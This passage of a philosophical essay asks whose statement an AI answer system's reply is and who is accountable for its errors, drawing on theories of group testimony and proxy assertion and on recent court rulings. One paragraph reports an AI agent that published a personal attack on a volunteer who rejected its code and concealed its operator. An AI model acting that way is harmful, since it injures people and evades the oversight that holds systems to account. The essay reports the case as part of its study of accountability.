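| The time is convenient | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The facilities are adequate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three hold | No | No | No | Yes |

The club announces that the library meets all its conditions, although no member thinks so. Ludwig doesn't regard the club as an agent in its own right. On his account, the announcement is sincere if the members are jointly committed to acting on it, for example by planning around Fridays at the library.

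Deborah Tollefsen (2007), in *Group testimony*, argues that hearers can judge a group's reliability without judging its members. Someone who compares a weather service's forecasts with the weather can learn how far to believe the service without knowing any of its forecasters. In a later article, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Collective Epistemology*, Tollefsen adopts the assurance view and concludes that only some groups can testify, because making statements isn't enough.

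In *Group Testimony?*, Miranda Fricker asks whether institutions are ever real testifiers or only sources of information. She answers that members can make their group a testifier partly by jointly committing to be trustworthy on some range of questions. Lackey objects that a tobacco company that lies about smoking has testified without any such commitment. The objection seems right, though Fricker's condition may still describe the kind of group worth believing.

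Lackey's own account starts from spokespeople, who often have to improvise. Suppose a tobacco company tells its spokesman to maintain that smoking is safe, whatever anyone asks. A reporter asks about a disease that nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesman says that smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey holds that the company has asserted this. If so, a company can assert something that none of its members has considered. But Lackey also requires the spokesman to intend to convey the information, and it is doubtful that an answer system has such an intention.

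This account isn't settled. In *Authority and group assertion*, Garibay Garcia rejects the standard view that groups assert only by coordinating their members or using spokespeople.

### A timetable, a weather service and an encyclopedia

A railway tells passengers that there is a 14:07 on the second Sunday in March, even if software worked out the timetable and no employee has ever thought about that train. The railway also runs its trains by the timetable, so it is committed to its statement in much the way Ludwig describes, and it can act to make the statement true.

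A weather service's computers may forecast rain for a village without any forecaster reading the forecast before the villagers do. It still seems natural to say that the service told the villagers to expect rain. The service can't make its forecasts true, but it chose the method, publishes the results under its own name and can compare them with what happened.

Encyclopedias that anyone can edit are harder to classify. Tollefsen's *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* asks whether Wikipedia is a source of testimony and, if so, what kind. If a vandal adds a false date and an editor removes it four minutes later, it would be odd to say that Wikipedia had testified to that date. A sentence that has survived years of editors' attention is a better candidate for Wikipedia's testimony.

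The reply about the water resembles the village forecast because a company's software produced it automatically, and the vandal's date because nobody responsible for its accuracy had looked at it. To decide which resemblance matters more, we need to explain what makes one party's words count as another's.

### Proxy assertion

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) proposes such an account for software that writes sentences, such as a program that gives driving directions. Directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk may run to more than a hundred steps, and perhaps no human had considered that route before the program produced it. The engineers therefore didn't determine the directions in the way that a thermometer's maker determines what it will show at each temperature. Nickel concludes that the software is the author of the content. But he thinks it would be absurd to hold a computer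 accountable for an assertion, so he assigns responsibility to someone else.

His model is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the brands or the exact price, so he leaves Lisa to talk to the shopkeeper and adapt to what is on the shelf. But if someone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one to answer. In the same way, a company could make a *proxy assertion*, an assertion that one party makes through the words of another.

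Ludwig sets out what this takes when the proxy is a human spokesperson:

1. The principal, meaning the person or group being represented, has authorised the spokesperson.
2. The audience understands how speaking through a spokesperson works.
3. The audience knows that this spokesperson has the principal's authority.

Once these arrangements are in place, the principal can be asleep when the spokesperson speaks, and the spokesperson doesn't have to believe the message. If Richard Nixon knew that a statement made on his behalf was false, Nixon lied, whatever his spokesman believed. Answer systems therefore look like promising candidates for the role of spokesperson, since having no beliefs wouldn't disqualify them.

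The case for calling the company the testifier is strongest when it uses a chatbot for its own business. If an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a second bag costs £30, it is reasonable to say that the airline told the customer the price. The airline has a baggage policy and put the chatbot there to explain it, and the customer knows this.

### Whose spokesperson?

Lisa clearly represents Bart, but a typical answer from a general-purpose chatbot has no clear principal, because no human takes a direct part in producing it. This is Williams and Bayne's main objection to the proxy account. In the water example, the candidates for principal include the company that runs the product, the developer of the model if that is a different company, and the utility whose press release the system used.

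Users may disagree about whether the company is the testifier. *AI users blame news sites for chatbot errors, urge regulators to act* (Hersey, 2025) reports a BBC study in which people partly blamed the original news sources for AI assistants' mistakes. If some of the audience thinks an answer comes from the BBC, Ludwig's third condition may not be met.

Ludwig's account doesn't require every hearer to accept the arrangement, however. Lackey imagines a sexist town that ignores the police department's first spokeswoman, and points out that she still speaks for the department. Ludwig replies that the wider community sustains the legal system that gives her this authority. So one user's confusion about who is speaking wouldn't determine whose statement an answer is. But Ludwig's reply depends on a settled practice in the wider community, and there isn't one yet for general-purpose answer systems.

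Williams and Bayne accept that some cases have a clearer principal. In an example they take from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system issues. They object that this covers only systems that speak for an organisation that endorses their output in this way, and most conversations with chatbots aren't like that.

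A further reason to think that the water reply wasn't the AI company's assertion is that a spokesperson represents the principal's views, and the company had no view about lead in this resident's district. The tobacco spokesman had never heard of the disease, but his answer followed from a position that the tobacco company had given him. Nothing the AI company had decided implied that the water met the standard.

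### Mouthpiece or speaker

The other objection, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma. Some proxies are mouthpieces who only read out a script, so only the principal asserts anything. Others, such as press secretaries, are free to interpret the principal's position. They also make assertions, about what the principal believes, and people can sanction them for getting this wrong. If a chatbot is a mouthpiece, the proxy account leaves out how much more a chatbot does than a talking clock. If it is like a press secretary, it needs understanding, intentions and openness to sanction, and people turned to the proxy account because chatbots lack these.

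This objection is less damaging if the question is whether the *company* has told someone something. Williams and Bayne want a theory that explains why chatbots seem so much like speakers, and treating them as mouthpieces doesn't explain it. But Nickel can say that route software does more than read a script, because it composes new sentences, and less than a press secretary, because it doesn't assert anything. The company could make the assertion instead. So the proxy account's main problem is that no principal has taken on that role.

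### The speech-act responsibility gap

If neither the company nor the chatbot can be held to what the chatbot said, nobody can. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* calls this a speech-act responsibility gap and illustrates it with an imaginary Amazon assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning in its owner's home. If someone orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes them an apology, because they were buying from Amazon. But suppose the assistant agrees to turn the oven on at six, and the owner comes home to a cold dinner. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device is still learning and that mistakes are part of how it learns. The owner seems to have been given a promise that Amazon didn't make.

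The paper argues that it is better to widen our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots than to deny that they really speak, because denying it would leave us with no words for what they do.

Denying that chatbots speak may matter less than this suggests. People already say that a map "says" there is a bridge, or that a clock "says" noon, without supposing that either has asserted anything, and they can still call the map wrong. But they can't hold a map to a commitment, and if chatbots don't speak, users can't hold chatbots to one either.

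If we widened responsibility and decided that the chatbot owes the resident a correction, the company would still have to carry out that duty in practice. The chatbot can't change the length limit, contact other residents who got the same reply or pay for a water filter, so its duty would soon become the company's.

The oven example also depends on learning that happens after the sale and outside Amazon's control, whereas the company in the water example fully controlled the display that cut the qualification. A company can reasonably defend itself by saying that its system worked as designed only if the design was reasonable.

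### Authorising answers in advance

A company could try to close the gap by deciding beforehand that whatever its system displays counts as its own statement. Railways do something similar. Software assembles announcements from live data, so no employee has considered the sentence "The 9:12 will leave from platform 4", but the railway has decided in advance to announce whatever platform the signalling data give. If the data are wrong, the railway has still made a false announcement, and its staff correct it.

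So it doesn't matter that the railway couldn't foresee the particular sentence. Its rule determines what to say about each train, and staff know what kinds of sentence can result and how to check them.

An AI company's instructions are much less specific than the railway's rule, which covers the platform number. Ludwig holds that a principal may disown details more specific than anything it intended. In 2017, for example, people didn't take the Trump administration to be committed to its press secretary's claim that Hitler hadn't used chemical weapons. By Ludwig's test, a company that gave only a general instruction to answer questions accurately could disown a "Yes" about one district.

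The company could give up that freedom. Ludwig notes that a principal can authorise a spokesperson to commit it to things it never intended, much as a general power of attorney does. Lackey's distinction between rogue and bad spokespeople would then apply. Rogue spokespeople exceed their authority and speak only for themselves, whereas bad ones stay within it but do the job carelessly, and what they say still counts as the principal's statement. Under a blanket authorisation, the water reply would be like a bad spokesperson's mistake, and the company would have told the resident something false.

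But a company that did this would soon contradict itself. Answer systems can give different replies to the same question, so the company might tell one resident that the district's water had passed and a neighbour that it had failed. When a railway announces two platforms for the same train, it withdraws one of them. The AI company would likewise need some way to find conflicting answers and withdraw the false ones if it were to mean anything by its blanket authorisation.

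The company couldn't check every answer. If a system gives 100 million answers a day and a person needs one minute to check each, the company would need more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days. Checking the procedure that produces the answers takes far less work. If about 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample of roughly 1,800 is enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

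That estimate could justify an endorsement of the system's answers in general, but it is weak evidence about its answers to unusual questions. If one question in 100,000 comes from someone in a district that failed a water test, there is a 98% chance that the sample contains no such question. The weather service has an easier task because it answers the same few questions for every place and can compare each forecast with what happened. An AI company could make its task more like the weather service's by endorsing only the kinds of answer it has tested, such as official exchange rates or the opening hours of public libraries.

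The company therefore seems able to authorise answers in advance, even ones that nobody foresaw. But that authorisation is hard to take seriously when the company hasn't tested answers of that kind. Sparrow and Flenady would put this in terms of vouching, since the company would be accepting responsibility for quality it had no grounds to expect.

### Disclaimers and invitations

Whether a company has authorised its system's answers depends partly on what it tells users, and it may tell them different things in different places. The imaginary manual for Alexa 2.0 promises "great conversations" and support at any hour, but also warns, "Don't expect it to get everything right immediately!" Google describes AI Overviews as a way to get the gist of a complicated question. This is a milder invitation, since Google also points readers to links.

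A company can attach two kinds of disclaimer to its system's answers. It can warn that they may contain mistakes. This doesn't show that the company isn't speaking, because a doctor can admit that doctors make mistakes and still tell a patient that a lump is harmless. The company can also state that the answers aren't its own statements, much as a newspaper may state that the letters it prints are their writers' views. This second kind does withhold authorisation, provided that users can be expected to notice it. Unlike a newspaper's letters, though, an AI answer may have no other author who can answer for it.

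A company that invites people to rely on its answers and disowns them in the small print benefits from both. Ludwig describes a similar case in politics. When asked whether Donald Trump believed a denial by Barack Obama, Trump's spokeswoman said she herself wasn't "buying" it, but that she couldn't speak for the president. Viewers could take her remark as the administration's view, and the administration could later say it wasn't. Ludwig observes that such vagueness is useful to principals, though it is much less useful to their audiences.

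Companies may not be able to disown the answers in court either. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German court rejected a defence that treated a company's chatbot as a third party.

### What institutional epistemic responsibility includes

Institutional epistemic responsibility consists of an organisation's own duties to supply accurate information and correct its errors. These duties can't be just the sum of its employees' duties. In the water example, no engineer had the job of comparing the displayed reply with the utility's results, and the company was responsible for assigning that job. A company can fail in its duties even when no employee has failed in theirs, just as the chess club could accept a conclusion that no member accepted.

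Five duties seem central: sourcing, testing, monitoring, correction and notice of limits.

Sourcing means using evidence that can settle the question and showing it to the reader. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, argues that AI outputs should be backed by warrants that people can challenge, not by confidence alone. A resident of district 4 can't check a confident "Yes", but if the reply cites the utility's result for district 9, they can see that the result is for the wrong place. Good sourcing also separates the source's words from the system's, so readers don't blame a broadcaster or a utility for something it never said.

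Testing has to cover the replies users read, including replies about places that failed a test or lost a service, even though few users ask about those places.

The company needs to monitor its system because one that passed its tests in March may be using different sources by June. It can sample answers, look for clusters of complaints, and publish the results by subject and date. Tollefsen's point that hearers can assess a group without assessing its members holds only if they can see some record of how the group has done.

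Errors are harder to correct in an answer system than in a newspaper. Newspaper readers all see the same article, so one of them can spot an error and a printed correction can reach the rest. Each user of an answer system gets a separate reply, and the resident cannot know who else read the same "Yes". Only the company might have a record of those people, so it should fix the fault and, when the matter is as serious as lead, try to tell those who received the false answer. If it keeps no such record, perhaps for good privacy reasons, it has more reason to prevent the error.

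A notice about an answer's limits should be specific enough to act on. "Results differ by district, and this reply covers the city as a whole" would have prompted the resident to look up the district. A general warning that AI can make mistakes appears equally often beside good and bad answers, so it doesn't help users tell them apart.

These duties cost money and should vary with the stakes. A system that recommends films doesn't need the same precautions as one that answers questions about drinking water.

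### Duties without speaking

A company could owe all this even if it never asserts what its system displays. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. Those drivers have a complaint against the retailer and the engineers without having to prove that either asserted anything about the route. Similarly, a proposed statement from the US Federal Trade Commission treats deceiving consumers about an AI system's objectives as unlawful, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*. Whether the company acted unlawfully depends on what it did to consumers, regardless of whose words the system's answers are.

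People can also have a complaint when someone is careless. A town council that puts up a public clock doesn't tell each passer-by the time, but if people come to depend on the clock, the council ought to keep it right or cover its face while it is broken. The council has this duty because it supplies something that people predictably rely on and is able to maintain it. The same is true of the company behind an answer system.

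If the company isn't the speaker, the resident can't complain that it broke its word, because a company usually owes the duty to maintain a product to its users in general. But even if the company were the speaker, it couldn't usefully answer "Why did you think my water was safe?", because nobody there thought so. The resident can still ask why the display removed the sentence about the districts, and the company can answer that.

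## Who is accountable for structural distortion

The company behind the water system could explain why its display removed the sentence about the districts. It is accountable for the removal only if somebody can demand that explanation and act on it. Who caused the false reply, who deserves blame for it and who must pay are separate questions that are easily confused with accountability. With a structural distortion, all four questions can have different answers.

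### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

The human raters who preferred short, direct replies helped cause the false "Yes", since the model might otherwise have opened with the exception. Few people would blame them, because blame requires that someone knew better or should have, and the raters didn't know that a display would cut the replies short. Liability is a legal duty to stop a harm or pay for it, and the law sometimes places it on people who did nothing wrong. In many places, for example, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite that nobody could have predicted.

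The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI. The forum can be a court, a regulator, an auditor, a profession, the press or the people affected, though some of these can impose much heavier consequences than others.

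Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, illustrates accountability with Magna Carta. Under the 1215 charter, the barons of England were to elect 25 of their number as a forum. Any four of them could take a complaint to the king and demand redress, and the 25 could enforce the charter by arms. Kun regards punishment as a way to improve future conduct. If the company compensated the resident but kept the length limit, it would have met a liability, but the next resident would still read "Yes".

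The chatbot can't be held accountable in place of the company. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that when an AI system makes a bad decision, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. A possible lawsuit can therefore give only the company, not the chatbot, a reason to add a check beforehand.

### Many hands

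Accountability often fails because too many contributors leave nobody clearly answerable. Freiman finds this "problem of many hands" in AI answers. Work on computing usually discusses it alongside three other barriers, which Nguyen and colleagues trace to a 1996 paper by Helen Nissenbaum. People treat errors as "bugs" that are nobody's fault, shift blame to a scapegoat, or claim the benefits of owning a system while disclaiming responsibility for its harms.

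Nguyen and colleagues distinguish four situations in which the problem of many hands arises. Responsibility can spread across the teams of one organisation or across several organisations in a supply chain. It can also spread along chains that keep growing, as when AI agents start further agents. Finally, a dominant firm can set terms that shield it from the rules that apply to everyone else.

These situations need different remedies. If the water system's retrieval, model and display teams all work for one company, that company can put one person in charge of whole replies. If they work for three companies, the companies could agree to a similar arrangement by contract, but a small firm that rents its model from a very large one may not get the terms it needs.

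### Who could have prevented the false "Yes"

Suppose one firm developed the water system's model, a second runs the search, and a third combines the two in a product and designs the display. The third firm hired outside evaluators to test the product. We can compare these parties, the utility's press office and the user by asking what each controlled, what it could have foreseen, how it benefited and what it could now correct.

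| Party | Control | Foresight | Benefit | Power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press office | Wrote the reassuring heading | Could expect people to read only the heading | Good publicity | Can rewrite the release |
| Model developer | Trained the model to put the direct answer first | Knew that some products shorten replies | Fees | Can change the order of replies |
| Search operator | Ranked the release first | Knew that headings can omit exceptions | Fees | Can favour results for the right district |
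| Deploying company | Chose the parts and the length limit | Could have tested complete replies | Subscriptions or advertising | Can restore the exception and warn users |
| Evaluators | None over the product | Could have tried a failing district | Fees | Can report the fault |
| User | Chose the question | Saw no sign of a missing exception | A quick answer | Can check the utility's report and complain |

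The deploying company is the most accountable because it alone chose how the parts fit together, and because it can repair the display and warn other users. It should therefore be the first to explain the error, even if a court later finds that others share the liability.

The other parties owe narrower explanations. The press office should explain why it wrote "Water meets lead standard" above a figure of 11 districts out of 13, and the evaluators should say which addresses they tried. The user also benefited by getting a quick answer, but when that answer turns out to be false, the benefit hardly makes it fair to hold them responsible for the harm.

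These tests also bear on different questions. Control and foresight matter most for blame. Benefit is a reason to make a party pay compensation even when it is not at fault, since whoever profits from a risky arrangement can fairly be asked to cover some of the losses. The power to correct matters most for accountability, because only a party that can change something can do better next time.

Once a complaint has shown the engineers what the length limit does, they can foresee the next false "Yes". If they keep the limit, they can be blamed for that answer, even though neither the display nor the model has changed.

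### Intention at every layer

Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that people can be held accountable even when many were involved, because each of them did something on purpose. Machine learning can't begin until a person has chosen an objective for the system to optimise. A developer then selects data and trains the model, a deploying company chooses an audience and safeguards, and a user writes a prompt. Hilbert calls the output "a composite of layered human intents". After release, operators and users have a duty to watch for harm and respond to it.

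Hilbert would divide responsibility by asking what each party intentionally did, whether that contributed to the harm, whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, and what share the party should bear. A more specific intention brings more responsibility. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way has chosen the result, while the maker of a fair die has chosen only the possible results and their odds. But if a certain run of rolls would injure someone, the maker of the fair die should have foreseen that the run would eventually come up. On this view, a language model is a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developers are responsible for how they weighted it.

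This works well for some structural distortions. One of Hilbert's examples is an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify. Nobody intended this, but identifiable people chose the stand-in and could have chosen another.

Hilbert's argument is compatible with the premise that no part of an answer system intends to inform. Hilbert finds intentions to optimise a score or reach an audience, but none to tell this resident that the water met the standard. Hilbert similarly distinguishes the functional intent that is enough for negligence or agency law from the communicative intent that courts look for under American free-speech law. A company can therefore be responsible for an answer that nobody meant to give.

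### Unaccountability by design

Nguyen and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible. They compare being accountable to being a company director, which requires institutions that create the role and someone capable of filling it. When no capable person is available, they call the unaccountability "constitutive", meaning that it is part of how the arrangement works.

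They drew 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent wrote and published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent had a human-seeming identity and its own blog, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. It posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

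OpenClaw is an extreme case, as they acknowledge, and a commercial answer system at least carries a company's name. Their general claim, that no effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement persists, is also nearly true by definition, because any effort that succeeded would presumably count as changing the arrangement.

More usefully, they place failures of accountability on a scale of difficulty. Some need only existing measures, such as naming a responsible person. Others need new laws or incentives, which firms that benefit from the current ones will resist. Accountability is conceptually impossible only at the far end, where people try to hold accountable a machine that can't understand or suffer a penalty. In those cases, a government can restrict the system's use or make people liable regardless of fault.

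Hilbert wants to hold people responsible from the start, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They differ over whether there will always be someone it is fair to hold responsible.

### A distortion that no single layer contains

The water example is a good test of this because the model and the display together caused the distortion. The model put the exception after the direct answer, and the display showed only the opening.

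| | Display shows the whole reply | Display shows only the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Model puts the exception first | Resident sees it | Resident sees it |
| Model puts the exception last | Resident sees it | Resident misses it |

Only one of the four combinations misleads the resident. The model's developer can truthfully say that the reply was fine until the display cut it, and the display's designers that their limit would have been harmless with a different model. But both choices made a difference to the harm.

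Splitting the responsibility in half leaves out the press office, whose heading was also necessary. Perhaps each party should then bear a third, although nothing about the model or the display has changed. Hilbert accepts that some contributions can't be separated. In those cases the law can apply joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the whole sum from any one of the parties and leaves the parties to settle their shares among themselves.

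Hilbert's chain holds in this version, because the deploying company chose the combination of model and display and could have tested it. Suppose the company tested it in March, when the model still put exceptions first, and in June the developer reversed the order in an unannounced update. The developer meant to improve the model's replies, and the company meant to use whatever version the developer supplied, but nobody chose to combine the updated model with this display.

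Hilbert could reply that unannounced updates are a known risk of renting a model, so the company should have kept testing. That seems right, but the argument is harder to apply to a slow change across the web, in which thousands of press offices independently learn to put a reassuring answer in the heading. Each office chooses its heading intentionally, but possibly no one along the chain was careless.

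Hilbert's argument establishes that there is always somebody to question, which is what accountability requires, but not that there is always somebody to blame. The compensation schemes that Hilbert proposes as models partly allow for the possibility that nobody is to blame. American law on polluted sites makes each contributor liable for its share of the clean-up and puts the burden on the contributor to prove otherwise. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for the US vaccine injury fund, and about 60% of the fund's awards are settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

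### Whose statement is it in court?

Courts have mostly dealt with simpler cases, in which an answer was plainly false and somebody could say how it had hurt them. The most detailed judgment so far concerns Google's AI Overviews.

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a German publisher's name and the German word for "scam", a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices, including subscription traps. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated firms, much as in the example of the two roofing companies. The article it cited first didn't mention the publisher.

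On 28 May the LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, prohibited Google from repeating most of these claims about the publisher and its subsidiary. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own content because it gave an answer in its own words and structure, made claims that none of the linked pages made, and came from an AI system that only Google could influence.

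The court didn't need to find that anyone had meant to defame the publisher or had been careless, because under the rule it applied, whoever interferes with another's rights can be required to stop, regardless of fault. The absence of a speaker with beliefs hurt Google's case. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court gave less weight to the overview's opinions because an algorithm had produced them and they expressed nobody's conviction.

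"Own content" is a legal classification, and it doesn't settle whether Google told anyone anything by proxy assertion. It does resemble Lackey's definition of testimony in taking account of the hearer, because German courts ask whether a sensible average user would think a website's operator had accepted responsibility for what appears there.

A Berlin court reached a different result four days later. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes a perfume company's complaint that AI Overviews named its brands while pointing shoppers to cheaper imitations. The court decided that Google wasn't using the trademarks for its own business. It noted that the overviews reflected the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The two rulings don't contradict each other, because the Berlin case concerned trademark law.

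Together, though, they suggest that a company is safer the more closely its answers follow their sources. That would be a reasonable rule for invented facts, but it would do little about an answer that leaves out a crucial sentence while staying faithful to a source in every sentence it includes.

Accountability is easier to assign when a business uses a chatbot to speak about itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions (Schneier on Security, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.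 The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts.

In a similar German case, a clinic tried to treat its chatbot as a third party. Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI* that the chatbot described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making such claims. The ruling was not yet final in early June.

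A Hamburg court ruled similarly in a case about Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had falsely claimed that a German association received government funding. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that the court held operators liable for such statements when the public can read them.

None of these results required an intention to mislead. Carelessness mattered in the Air Canada case, while the Munich court required only that the statement was unlawful and attributable to Google.

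### Do warnings protect the company?

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and received a reply falsely stating that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the reply as fact. The journalist had received warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes and a message that it couldn't open the document. The journalist soon established that the claim was false, and it did Walters no measurable harm. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent.

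Google made a related argument in Munich, that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied that people are liable for false statements even if a reader could disprove them with more research. German press law already protects people from false headlines, since many readers read only the front page. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. Similarly, the tribunal in the Air Canada case didn't expect a customer to check one part of the airline's website against another.

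The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws to different facts. The Georgia court considered one journalist who had been warned and didn't believe what he read, while the Munich court considered anyone who might search for the publisher. The resident is more like those searchers, because nothing in the display gave the resident a reason to look for a missing exception.

### What a company must do after a complaint

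The publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

For ordinary search results, German law requires a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court left open whether a company must check an AI answer before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google can't easily investigate whether a stranger's website is accurate, but it can compare its own overview with the pages the overview is based on. The court also worried about leaving the publisher with no remedy, because the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites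 over claims they had never made.

By the time of the judgment, different overviews had replaced the disputed ones, and one even warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. This didn't satisfy the court, because the system might produce something similar again. Structural distortions in general can recur in this way after a single output is corrected. If the water company corrects one resident's reply but keeps the length limit, it resolves that complaint without removing its cause.

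In the Air Canada case, the airline had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and had said it would update the chatbot, but it still had to compensate the passenger. Walters, by contrast, had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

The Munich order is preliminary. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. If a higher court accepts that description, the ruling may have little effect on distortions that come from the system's design.

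### When nobody has been defamed

Defamation law protects the reputation of a particular person or organisation. The reply about the water damaged nobody's reputation, and it flattered the utility. It harmed the people who believed it, and they have no claim in defamation.

A resident could try to sue for careless misinformation, as the airline passenger did. But the passenger knew what he had paid for his ticket and had kept a screenshot. The resident would have to discover the error, prove what the display had shown and show that the lead caused harm, perhaps years later.

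Other distortions cost each person too little to be worth a lawsuit. Suppose an answer system regularly leaves out the cheapest energy tariff, and 200,000 households each pay £15 too much. Together they lose £3 million, but no single household is likely to sue over its share. If a system's answers slightly favour one side of a political argument, there may be no loss that anyone could measure.

The Hamm case offers one way around this. CMS explains that the claimant, a consumer association, relied on unfair competition law and argued that the false titles would mislead consumers. It didn't have to produce a patient who had chosen the clinic because of them. However, that law deals with commercial conduct, and the chatbot was promoting the clinic's own services. An answer system that tells someone about a water utility isn't obviously promoting anything.

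American courts offer another way to assign accountability, based on product design. Section 230, a US law from 1996, shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. In a case against Meta and Google over social media, a California judge held that the law protects decisions about what to publish but not decisions about how to design a product, such as features that keep people scrolling. A claim about the water could therefore target the length limit directly, without first settling who was speaking, though someone with an injury would still have to bring it. Hilbert thinks Section 230 is irrelevant anyway when a language model writes the text itself.

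Regulators don't have to wait for such a person, but their powers are patchy. The Munich court noted that the EU's AI Act would only have let the publisher complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to whatever national law already allowed. In the United States, separate agencies regulate medicines, aviation, consumer finance and trade. The public institutes that test AI models across all these fields can't set conditions on a product's release or order a recall. A single length limit could remove exceptions from answers about lead, loans and drug doses at once, and Hilbert argues that no existing body covers that whole range. His proposals include a specialised agency and a rule that a product is presumed defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care.

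New rules also have to reach the people who build the systems. One condition that Nguyen and colleagues describe is that practitioners were often unaware of the standards that applied to their work or did not know how to put them into practice. This came up only in their interviews, not in the papers they reviewed.

An auditor who asked about an address in each of the city's 13 districts would soon find the two false answers. Without legal powers, though, the auditor could only publish them. Making the company explain them and change the display would take a forum with more authority.

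## What trustworthiness would require

Suppose a regulator made the company repair the display, and the system's answers about water became accurate. The resident would then have good reason to rely on them. Many philosophers would still say that the resident couldn't *trust* the system, because trust involves more than counting on something to work. If they are right, greater accuracy alone could not make an answer system a trustworthy testifier.

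### Trust and reliance

The distinction between trust and reliance is usually traced to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Someone we trust can betray us, because we have given them the power to harm something we care about. Trust usually leaves them some discretion. We expect a babysitter to judge what the children need, but one who paints the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even with the best intentions.

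Karen Jones says that an old car can be reliable, but that we can trust only things with wills (quoted in Nickel 2011, *Trust in Technological Systems*). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones understood "wills" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, and allowed that we could trust artificial agents. Her view therefore doesn't rule out trusting the company that runs a machine, though it rules out trusting the machinery itself.

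In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". On his view, calling AI trustworthy is a category mistake because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) surveys the arguments for this charge. Mark Ryan considers three accounts of trust. The first two require the trusted party to act from goodwill or accept moral responsibility, and Ryan thinks AI can do neither. The third requires only a calculation that the other party will perform. AI can satisfy this account, but Ryan regards it as describing reliance rather than trust. Joanna Bryson argues that trust exists only between peers, and that if we can hold the people behind a system to account, we don't need to trust the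 system itself.

Freiman warns that people who call AI trustworthy may start to hold it responsible for things only humans can answer for. Metzinger pointed out that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company more effective at behaving badly.

But there may be an attitude between merely predicting something and trusting a person. Nickel notes that if you bet on heads and the coin lands tails, you have no reason to be angry with the coin. You might reasonably be annoyed at a coin that a vending machine fails to recognise, because the coin was supposed to work. Nickel also denies that this attitude is always directed at the manufacturer. A driver who turns the key counts on the ignition to start the car, which no employee of the carmaker does for her.

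### Accounts that don't need goodwill

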